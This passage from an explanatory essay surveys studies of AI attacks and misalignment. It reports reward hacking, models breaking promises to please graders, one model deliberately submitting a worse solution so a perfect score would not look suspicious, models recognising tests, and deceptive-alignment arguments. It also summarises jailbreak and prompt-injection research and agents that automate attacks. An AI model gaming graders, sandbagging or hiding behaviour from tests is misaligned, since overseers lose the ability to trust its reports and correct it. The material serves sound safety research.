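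The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62 percent, so the last two rows assume that the pattern continues for better attackers. MMLU-Pro is also an approximate measure of a model's ability to attack or resist. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, probably because of how Meta had trained them. The Llama 2 models among them also often refused harmless requests. Heavy safety training can therefore keep a model safe for longer than the curve suggests. A better attack method would make models vulnerable sooner.

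Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less successful as models surpass them. They assume that a human expert would score 89.8 percent on the test. By the same formula, the expert's success rate would fall from 31 percent against an equally capable model to about 11 percent against one that scores 95 percent. But this assumes that people attack much as the four automated methods do, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people also learn from each success and reuse the trick elsewhere.

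This study found that more capable targets resist attacks better, while the Gemini team found that they don't always. The type of attack may explain the difference. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful, which more capable models tend to do better. An injected instruction can look like an ordinary task, so the model has to work out who wrote it.

### AI agents that search for attacks

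An attacker with a better model can also use it to invent new methods. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work of researchers who break published defenses. The benchmark includes 51 implementations of real defenses for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received the paper and the code and had to produce images that fooled the defended classifier.

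In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21 percent of the real defenses. In the results published later that year, a group of agents together broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the simplified ones. On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defenses, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent. The two were almost equal on the simplified defenses, so the newer model's advantage was mainly in dealing with messy research code. Other researchers had already published attacks that broke some of these defenses, but giving an agent the paper describing the attack barely improved its results.

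By 2026, AI agents were improving the attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published algorithms for attacking language models and let them write, test and revise new versions. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that checks messages for a company's other models. On 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing algorithm got past it 48 percent of the time and the best new one 80 percent. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 82 to 100 percent, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on unrelated models.

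The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier algorithms. Late in one run, an agent started gaming the test instead of improving the attack. But the agents' attacks still beat every published method, and the researchers regard their results as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

These algorithms need the target's gradients, which a hosted model doesn't expose. A company loses part of this protection if it puts a published filter in front of its hosted model, because attackers can download the filter and test attacks on it in private.

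In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system that used AI agents to attack Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, running on three Chinese models. The system didn't need gradients. Before each attack, it generated an explanation of why the attack should work, and it kept only explanations that later tests confirmed. With one attempt per new task, its attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best earlier automated method.

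The benchmarks' published attacks, replayed unchanged, would have been a stronger comparison. They succeeded 37 percent of the time, averaged over the same settings. The new system therefore improved on them by about 10 percentage points, and in one of the three groups of tasks it did no better.

Knowing why an attack works also helps the developer. When Mao and colleagues fixed the conditions that the successful attacks depended on, the attacks' success rate on one group of tasks fell by 41 points, 14 more than with the best general-purpose defense. A hosting company can run such a search on each new version before attackers see it.

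Automated testing has also made it easier to find out whether a defense works. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates injections tailored to a particular agent and defense. It tested five defenses that had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and found attacks that got past four of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's actions from outside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's designers reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent of the time.

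Recent leading models are harder to attack than the older defenses were, but repeated attempts still sometimes succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The first message succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of cases. After 15 rounds in which the attacker could see the target's answers, the success rate ranged from 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 19.0 percent, with GPT-5.4 at 11.1 percent.

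Some of this increase could come from repetition alone. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of working, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^15). The targets also had no memory of earlier rounds. A real company could notice repeated attempts, so its overall system might do better than the model alone.

### Can a cheap filter guard a more capable model?

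Companies usually want a filter to cost much less to run than the model behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a filter can't protect every possible model.

The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that someone can write quickly but nobody can read without a certain amount of computing. In the best-known version, the reader must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. Each step needs the previous result, so more computers don't speed it up.

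Suppose the filter can spend one second on a prompt and the model can spend ten. If a harmful request is inside a puzzle that takes five seconds to solve, the model can read the request but the filter can't. The filter could try to reject anything that looks like a puzzle, so in the proof the attacker encodes the puzzle in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt. No fast filter can then distinguish the result from a harmless prompt.

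The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter is much faster than the model. Two further theorems drop the speed assumption and apply to any filter that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial time). In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that even the filter knows, and the proof needs public-key encryption. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, which is not expected of an ordinary model but might happen if the model has a backdoor.

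Checking the answers instead of the prompts doesn't always solve the problem. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

The theorems prove that some models defeat every filter that takes little compute to run, but not that all models do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but note that attacks on cryptographic systems have often seemed contrived until somebody used them. The theorems also don't estimate how many real attacks a filter would miss.

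The proofs also leave a company several options. A filter can check the model's answers when harm is easy to recognize in them, as it may be with detailed instructions for making a weapon. A filter as capable as the model could solve the same puzzles, but it would be expensive, and the company would need a reason to trust it. The proofs also cover only filters that do not look inside the model. A company that hosts its own model can examine its internal activity as it processes a prompt, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety will require this kind of access.

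### Broad classifiers and quick patches

The best evidence for filters comes from tests in which many people tried to defeat them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples of harmful and harmless messages, which language models generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. The developers added many variations and automatically generated jailbreaks, aiming to cover far more kinds of attack than a fixed collection of old jailbreaks would.

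The developers then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The set had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and the participants knew how the system worked. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and the paper reports that the classifiers held up against universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a version for everyday use that needs less compute, followed a similar procedure with eight questions.

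This result is compatible with the failures that Nasr and colleagues found, because the tests defined success differently. A strategy that got answers to half of the forbidden questions would not count as a universal jailbreak, but the tests of the twelve defenses counted every individual success. The stricter definition makes sense if an attacker needs reliable help with many steps of a project, but it is less reassuring if one answer is enough to do harm. The participants were also people, so the hours they spent are weak evidence of how the classifiers would do against agents that can run thousands of experiments a day.

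A company can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach. After observing a few examples of a new jailbreak, the defender has a language model write many similar ones and trains a filter on them. The filter greatly reduced the success of that kind of jailbreak and of kinds it wasn't trained on, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) extends the idea to agents, using a system that revises its own safeguards after each failure. The resulting defenses did better than handcrafted ones against fixed attacks and stayed robust in two tests with adaptive attackers.

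Patching protects only against later attempts, because the company first has to notice the attack and can't take back an answer it has already given. The delay matters little if the attacker needs many answers over several weeks, but a great deal if an agent can delete a customer's files in a single step.

Even without a patch, newer models sometimes resist attacks that worked on older ones. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker needed at most 50 queries to find a text that always got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest defensive prompt. The attack failed in all 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5, but the attacker in that test was GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model than its target. The capability-gap curve would predict that failure, so the result doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 5 would do against an equally capable attacker.

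A newer model can also keep its predecessor's weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including terrorism and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes. This attack required neither a more capable attacker nor a new idea, and DeepSeek could have tested the new model against it before release.

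## Do training signals and tests set today hold for more capable models?

A hosted model can also fail its developer when no outsider attacks it. Developers use a training signal, usually a score for each answer, to teach a model how to behave, then test whether the training worked. They choose the signal before they know what the finished model will be able to do. The training process is the second mover because it then searches for behavior that scores well, and a capable enough model may also search for ways to score well.

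Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A training signal that produces good behavior in a weak model might not do so in a stronger one, because the stronger model can find ways to score well that the developers never considered.

### Blocking one bad plan at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes an early version of this worry. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. The AI then turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that no penalty covers, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin.

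Suppose an AI pursuing a goal finds a plan that its programmers dislike, and they add a penalty for that plan to the goal. The AI's new best plan is then often the one most like the old plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Each patch seems to work until the AI gains more options.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem: the AI searches for plans that serve a goal, the world contains too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the programmers can't state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a person can check every move. Chess fails the third because the rules define winning exactly.

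A commenter on the article accepted the reasoning but doubted that it mattered much. The commenter thought reasonable people won't build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many other reasons. Developers of language models have mostly trained a second model instead to predict which answers people prefer, but that model's score is still only a stand-in for what people want.

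### Drawing from a different barrel

Tests of a weak AI may not predict how a more capable version will behave, because statistics lets us generalize from a sample only to cases drawn from the same distribution, and the more capable version's behavior may come from a different one. Arbital's *Context disaster* discusses the proposal to test an AI while it is weak and release it only if it behaves well. John Danaher had called this proposal the "safety test objection" to predictions of catastrophe.

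One reason is that it has more options. Let V measure what people actually value, with zero as the value of never running the AI, and let U be the AI's own goal. If π₁ is the plan that scores best on U among a few options, and π₂ the one that scores best among many, the failure is

E[ V | π₁ ] > 0 but E[ V | π₂ ] < 0.

For example, a weak AI with the goal of producing smiles can do so only by being useful. A stronger one might stretch people's faces into smiles or make realistic models of smiling faces. Adding options can never lower the best achievable U, just as new training methods never leave a scraper worse off, but it can lower V without limit.

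Another reason is that an AI that understands its programmers might deceive them by behaving well only until they can no longer correct it. In a reply to Danaher quoted on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a stranger who will handle a ten-billion-dollar deal for you tomorrow. You can't test the stranger's honesty today by asking for five-dollar bills, because a con man would hand them over too. If one such stranger in ten is a con man and all of them hand over the bills, the chance that yours is a con man is still one in ten after a hundred bills.

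The argument about deception needs stronger assumptions than the argument about options. The AI must have aims that extend beyond the test and must know enough about its programmers to predict their reaction. Yudkowsky also limits his conclusion to evidence from short-term behavior and allows that a record of the AI's thoughts could reveal the first intention to hide something.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

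A model generalizes when it applies what it learned in training to new situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that at some point a system's abilities will start to generalize very far but its alignment won't. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, which gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex. When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Their abilities carried over to rocket engineering, but their desires no longer matched genetic fitness as closely.

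Soares argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so many kinds of training push systems toward general competence. Nothing comparable pushes them toward the aims their developers chose. Competence may even work against some safeguards, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that models tend to correct slight flaws in their abilities but not in their values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. It will eventually notice the mistake, because its code fails or its bridge design doesn't hold, and it can correct the rule. Now suppose that training to be nice also taught the model to want people to depend on it. This desire causes no such failure, and the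 model will judge it by the values it already has.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. When an AI is unsure whether people would like something, it can assume that they wouldn't. If Millidge is right, a model's understanding of what people want will generalize well beyond what it is able to do.

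This is a strong reply to anyone who expects capable models to misunderstand human values, but a weaker one to Soares, who expects them to understand those values and not care about them. Soares says that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, which makes his prediction hard to test ahead of time. He does name some things that would change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence.

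The comparison with evolution is also open to doubt. An early comment on Soares's post pointed out that any successful approach to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the comparison alone can't rule out such approaches. An obvious difference is that evolution involves no foresight or checking of results.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Millidge's case works well if people stay involved in each discovery and can give feedback on the new options it creates. Soares's case applies to systems that develop new ideas by themselves, keep the good ones and build on them for a long time, because such systems keep changing the situation their training prepared them for. The review expresses doubt that people will keep up with systems of the second kind.

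Millidge concedes that a reward model may have blind spots, and that training could find them if it optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint, especially if the reward model is much less powerful than the model being trained. Researchers have measured this effect.

### How much optimization can a fixed score take?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can push a model toward a higher score before its answers get worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

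They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

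R(d) = d( α − βd ) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d( α − β log d ) for reinforcement learning.

The number α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The table shows the results for assumed values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

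| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse answer than picking the best of five. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

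The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates what goes wrong. Out of 10 answers, the one that a proxy scored highest was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored almost four times as high as the sponge but the gold model scored below an average answer. Single questions are noisy, though, and the proxy's top answer out of 30,000, a pothole, got an even higher score from the gold model than the sponge did.

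Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true score still rises when the proxy's does, but only half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

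Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

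σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and 10 million allow at most 4.9σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about a quarter. More human feedback lets a developer optimize harder, but under the formula the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially, almost tripling for each further unit of KL divergence. The predicted square-root-of-log pattern fitted the results very well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

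### Stronger agents and fixed proxies

Making a model more capable is different from optimizing it more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. They warn against extrapolating because they tested only two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model on purpose.

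In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine imperfect reward functions and found that with five of them, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, the agents' behavior changed abruptly. They trained the agents in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and a video game) and made them more capable by enlarging their networks, training them longer, or giving them finer control or better information.

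In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, while large ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

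The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. Small networks didn't find the strategy of stopping the car, while language models of both sizes could already write long or odd answers. Greater capability did no harm in four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases. In one version of the video game, more capable agents did better on both the proxy and the true goal.

Both 2022 studies showed that a fixed score can stop tracking the true goal, sometimes without warning. But their systems were tiny by current standards, so they provide little evidence of how often today's models fail in this way.

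### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader (whatever scores its work) will reward. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly as its developer wants whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that cares about its developer's wishes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's stated the reverse. The first copy should then be more honest than the second if the model cares about its developer's wishes, and less honest if it seeks reward.

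The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
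| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach reward-seeking as a side effect, although the trend varied between tests and comes from a single training run. The 87 percent figure doesn't describe the released o3, because that model had safety training.

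Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

More training may not fix reward-seeking. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding examples where the habit leads to a low score. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well on those examples too, so training has nothing to correct. If the model guesses wrong, the correction may teach it only what that particular grader rewards.

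### Do more capable models misbehave more?

OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. We might expect the opposite if reward-seeking simply grew with capability.

OpenAI credits the better behavior to changes in the training data and in grading during reinforcement learning, so a developer can apparently make a stronger model behave better. But one comparison by the models' own developer is limited evidence. It also doesn't show whether Astra is still a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker that expects the grader to punish cheating won't cheat and will look just like an honest model.

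Measured rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. AISI uses another language model to check the record of each run for cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as minimum estimates.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests of behavior lose much of their value if the model can tell it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples from GPT-5.5 and other models. When told that the user and the grader preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user's way. Partly because they had expected this kind of problem, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt.

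Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In their own tests, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs but acted to please them in 39 to 42 percent. A developer who relied only on the written reasoning would therefore have missed some of the behavior.

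Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra much less likely than Sol to falsify data, but substantially more likely to mention in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Two models from one company can't establish a trend with scale, though, because they also differ in training.

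Even the direction of the trend may become hard to measure. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra did better than Sol on a hacking benchmark while writing only about a tenth as much. Astra may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so it could recognize more tests and mention fewer of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

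An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* agreed that the company's measures "will break discontinuously" at some point, but maintained that Astra is more aligned than Sol. Both claims can be true, since Astra may behave better in ordinary use today, while the same tests may reveal very little about a later model that recognizes them all as tests.

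### Is a trained model really like a scraper?

A model in training can exploit the proxy's errors without aiming to, whereas a company that trains a recognizer on cloaked photos is trying to defeat the cloak. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, yet it still finds the answers that the proxy overrates. Over-optimization resembles a waiting attacker in that it finds the flaws in a defense that has already been set.

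The difference in motive matters much more for tests. A highway agent that stops its cars on the ramp doesn't try to hide it, so anyone who measures commute times will notice. A model that recognizes the test and adjusts its behavior also makes the measurement unreliable. Yudkowsky's argument about the con man applies to this second kind of model, and the promise-breaking experiment suggests that training can produce at least some of what the argument requires. The experiment doesn't show that any model has long-term aims of its own, since a model can try to please each grader without planning beyond the task.

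Developers can also do things that the owner of a scraped portrait cannot. They can stop training before the true score falls, and they can collect new judgments on the model's latest answers to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance d over k reward models raises the final score by β d log k. Their formula implies that if the developer stops at the peak each time, k reward models allow k times the distance and k times the gain of one. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers expect that assumption to fail for large k.

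Overseers improve too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models withstood more optimization, and a developer can use each new generation of models to help judge the next. A training signal only has to work until the developer replaces it, whereas a protected portrait has to defeat every later recognizer. If judging stays easier than doing, as Millidge argues, and each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers could keep using one generation to help judge the next for a long time.

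For that to work, somebody has to notice each failure while it can still be corrected. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because users noticed and complained, and the company still had the previous version. If a model behaves well whenever it expects a grader, nobody has a reason to withdraw it. Its first visible failure may come in a setting without a grader, perhaps after it has taken actions that nobody can undo. Arbital's story of the happiness-seeking AI ends with the programmers applying a patch that seems to work. The AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and it comes up with its next bad plan only once it can resist further changes.

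No current evidence shows that a model can resist correction in that way, and supporters of gradual revision can fairly point to OpenAI's report that its newer model misbehaves less. But such results come mostly from tests, and Soares and Yudkowsky also predict good test results, so better scores on the same tests don't show which position is right. Methods that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as Højmark and colleagues' comparison of two copies with opposite beliefs, could provide stronger evidence if they keep working on models that have information about them.

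## Which fixed defenses can survive growth in capability?

Most of the fixed defenses that failed in earlier tests relied on the weakness of existing methods. A cloaked photo protects someone only until a recognizer learns to ignore the pattern, and a trained refusal holds only until somebody finds wording that gets past it. Other defenses have a firmer basis. We can sort them by what an attacker would need in order to win:

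- *Missing information.* The attacker needs a fact that isn't in anything they can obtain, so more intelligence or computing doesn't help.
- *A proof.* The attacker has to get around one of the proof's assumptions, because no attack works while they hold.
- *A hard computation.* The attacker already has enough information to find the answer, but needs far more computing power or a much better algorithm.
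- *The weakness of current methods.* The attacker needs only a better model or a new trick.

Missing information is the safest basis, because it doesn't depend on what anyone will be able to compute.

### Information the attacker doesn't have

No computer can break a one-time pad, however fast it is. The sender and receiver share a list of random numbers in advance, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by the next number, going back to A after Z. Suppose the message is STAY and the shifts are 9, 4, 20 and 7. The encrypted text is BXUF. An eavesdropper who tries every possible list will find that 9, 4, 20, 7 gives STAY, that 22, 12, 16, 1 gives FLEE, and that other lists give every other four-letter word. All the lists are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only the length of the message. For every message m and encrypted text c,

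P( m | c ) = P( m ).

Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of unlearning is the same condition applied to a model's weights.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers are random, secret and used only once. If the sender uses a list twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which cancels the shifts and leaves the difference between the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had reused pads. The list must also be as long as all the messages together, and the two sides must exchange it secretly beforehand, so hardly anyone uses one-time pads for ordinary internet traffic.

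Keeping data unpublished gives the same protection without any mathematics. No future model can learn a face from a photo that never left the owner's camera. Filtering a model's training data works partly for this reason.

Withholding one fact doesn't help if other published facts reveal it. Someone who posts under a pseudonym withholds their name, yet picking one person out of eight billion takes only about 33 bits of information, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. A detail that applies to one person in a thousand supplies about 10 bits. Three such details, if independent, leave about eight people. A few years of forum posts can easily mention a profession, a home town and an unusual hobby.

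Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to identify people automatically from their pseudonymous posts. Their system extracted identifying details from the posts, searched for people who fitted them and compared the most likely candidates. At best, it found 68 percent of the true matches with 90 percent of its answers correct. The best method without language models found almost none. The posts had always contained the identifying information, but a human investigator had needed hours per person to use it.

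A model can't extract more information about an author than their posts contain, but more capable models can extract more of it. Testing whether today's models can identify an author therefore reveals little about what later models could do with the same posts.

### Encryption that relies on hard computations

Nearly all everyday encryption is computational, meaning that an attacker could break it with enough computing. In RSA, a widely used method from 1977, the recipient publishes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. N determines the primes completely, so an attacker already has all the necessary information and lacks only a fast way to factor N.

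Cryptography is the best-tested kind of fixed defense. Researchers have publicly attacked the main methods for decades, and users can add a large safety margin with little extra computation. If an attacker has to try every key, one extra bit of key length doubles the work. Suppose attackers can try 2^80 keys today and their capacity doubles every year. A 128-bit key would then hold for another 48 years. Protective perturbations can't be given a similar margin without becoming more visible.

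A security margin can also protect against some improvements in attack methods. AES-128, a standard cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test attacks on weaker versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on such a version, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The version attacked has seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, so the full cipher still has a margin of three rounds. The same model took about 60 hours to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK was still under evaluation and no production system used it, so the discovery harmed no users.

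Predicting how many years a margin will last is much harder. In 1999 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, published LCS35, a time-lock puzzle like those in Ball and colleagues' proof about filters. He designed it to take about 35 years to solve, allowing for computers getting faster. It required about 80 trillion squarings in a row and used a 2048-bit product of two primes.

Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop. A second team was a few weeks from finishing the same calculation on programmable chips, which needed only about two months. Fabrot's computer did roughly 700,000 squarings per second, and the chips did about 15 million.

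Both still did all 80 trillion squarings, so neither found a mathematical shortcut. Rivest's assumption that the steps can't be skipped held up, but he misjudged how quickly hardware and software could do each step.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In December 2009, a team factored a 768-bit RSA number. They estimated in *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus* that a 1024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder. According to *768-bit Number Factored* (2010), the team thought academics could well factor one within a decade, and recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys within three to four years. Nearly 17 years later, the public record was still below 1024 bits. The advice was still sound, because switching too early does far less harm than switching too late.

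### Two factoring records in September 2026

The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a factor of RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as the 829-bit number (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

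The second calculation used about 30 GPU-years of computing over ten days, equivalent to running about 1,100 graphics chips the whole time. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to these chips. As with LCS35, better engineering made a known calculation faster.

These records did not come close to threatening the keys in ordinary use, which have at least 2048 bits. Cook (2026) estimates in *New RSA number factored* that the 862-bit number had a security level of 74 bits and that a 2048-bit key has 107, so breaking the key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort. If computing capacity doubled every year and factoring methods stayed the same, closing that gap would take about 33 years.

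The estimate depends heavily on factoring methods staying the same. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to factor 1024-bit keys and another to forge signatures made with them. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

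On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, these flaws "have always existed". The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They also moved up their own switch to newer encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

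The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how much an attack would cost. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. This could mean an attack would still be very expensive, or only that nobody else is known to have one.

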